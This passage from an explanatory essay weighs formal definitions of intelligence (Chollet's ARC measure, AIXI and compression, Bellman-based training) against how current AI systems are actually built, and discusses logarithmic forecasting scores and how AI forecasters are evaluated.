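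The fall in price is impressive, but Chollet's formula divides by built-in knowledge and relevant experience, not price. The o3 preview had trained on the public ARC puzzles and an enormous amount of text, and nobody knows how much of that to count. A high score therefore shows that a system can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, which some critics doubted, but not that it learned to do so efficiently. ARC-AGI-3, a later version, comes closer to the definition. It puts systems in unfamiliar games without instructions and compares the number of actions they need with the number people need.

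### Whether the theory produced the systems

A definition can also be useful by helping people build things. Genewein and colleagues connect the training of language models with AIXI through data compression. If a model gives probability $q$ to the word that comes next, a compression program using that model needs $-\log_2 q$ bits to store the word. That is 1 bit when $q$ is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when $q$ is 0.9. Developers train models to make this number small on average, which in effect trains the models to compress text. Solomonoff's method is the ideal version of the same thing, because it averages over every computable way the text could have arisen.

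Work from 2023 and later strengthens the connection. According to Genewein and colleagues, a good enough predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's work, and a large enough model trained this way could in principle approach the universal predictor. Such a model would still need explicit planning, and they consider it an open question how well today's agent software provides it. They also list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of present models.

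This theory explains after the fact why the method might work. Developers mostly didn't use it to find the method, as Genewein and colleagues concede. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't immediately enough to build a modern engine. The comparison is a little generous, because engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate how far an engine falls short of the theoretical limit, and nobody can calculate how far a language model falls short of AIXI.

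The simpler definition fits present systems better. Developers choose a numerical objective and adjust the model to score better on it, first by training on text and then through reinforcement learning, which uses Bellman's mathematics. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, point out that a chatbot trained on users' approval is already an agent by this standard. They add that a Bellman equation can be satisfied in many trivial ways, so the mathematics alone doesn't distinguish impressive systems from trivial ones.

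### Forecasts as decisions with an exact score

Forecasting contests use the same logarithm to grade people and machines. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$. With a logarithmic score, the forecaster expects

$$p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is highest when $q=p$. Someone who believes 70% expects −0.61 from reporting it honestly and −0.76 from exaggerating to 90%. Choosing a number to report is therefore a complete decision problem, with an objective that nobody disputes and an answer that reality supplies later.

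The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems and people answer the same questions. These contests come close to the test that Landgrebe and Smith asked for, because no training data can contain events that haven't happened yet. If AI systems did as well as the best human forecasters, that would be strong evidence against the view that they can't cope with a changing social world. It would be weaker evidence against Binmore's view, because the question writer has already listed the possible answers and the forecaster doesn't have to decide what to do about them.

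A good general record also doesn't show that a system will do a particular job well. Benthall and Clark, who offer an argument but no experiments, doubt that any amount of general performance could validate a system for one firm's use, because the firm's circumstances were not in the training data. Small error rates also compound, so an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes four steps correctly only 66% of the time, if its errors are independent. Benthall and Clark propose that firms put more effort into stating what they want and testing for it.

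They find this ironic, because a firm that states its goal precisely may no longer need a large general model. The delivery robot's single trip is an extreme case. Once the designer has fixed the routes and their values and measured the chance of a fall, one line of code that compares that chance with 0.12 decides as well as any language model could.
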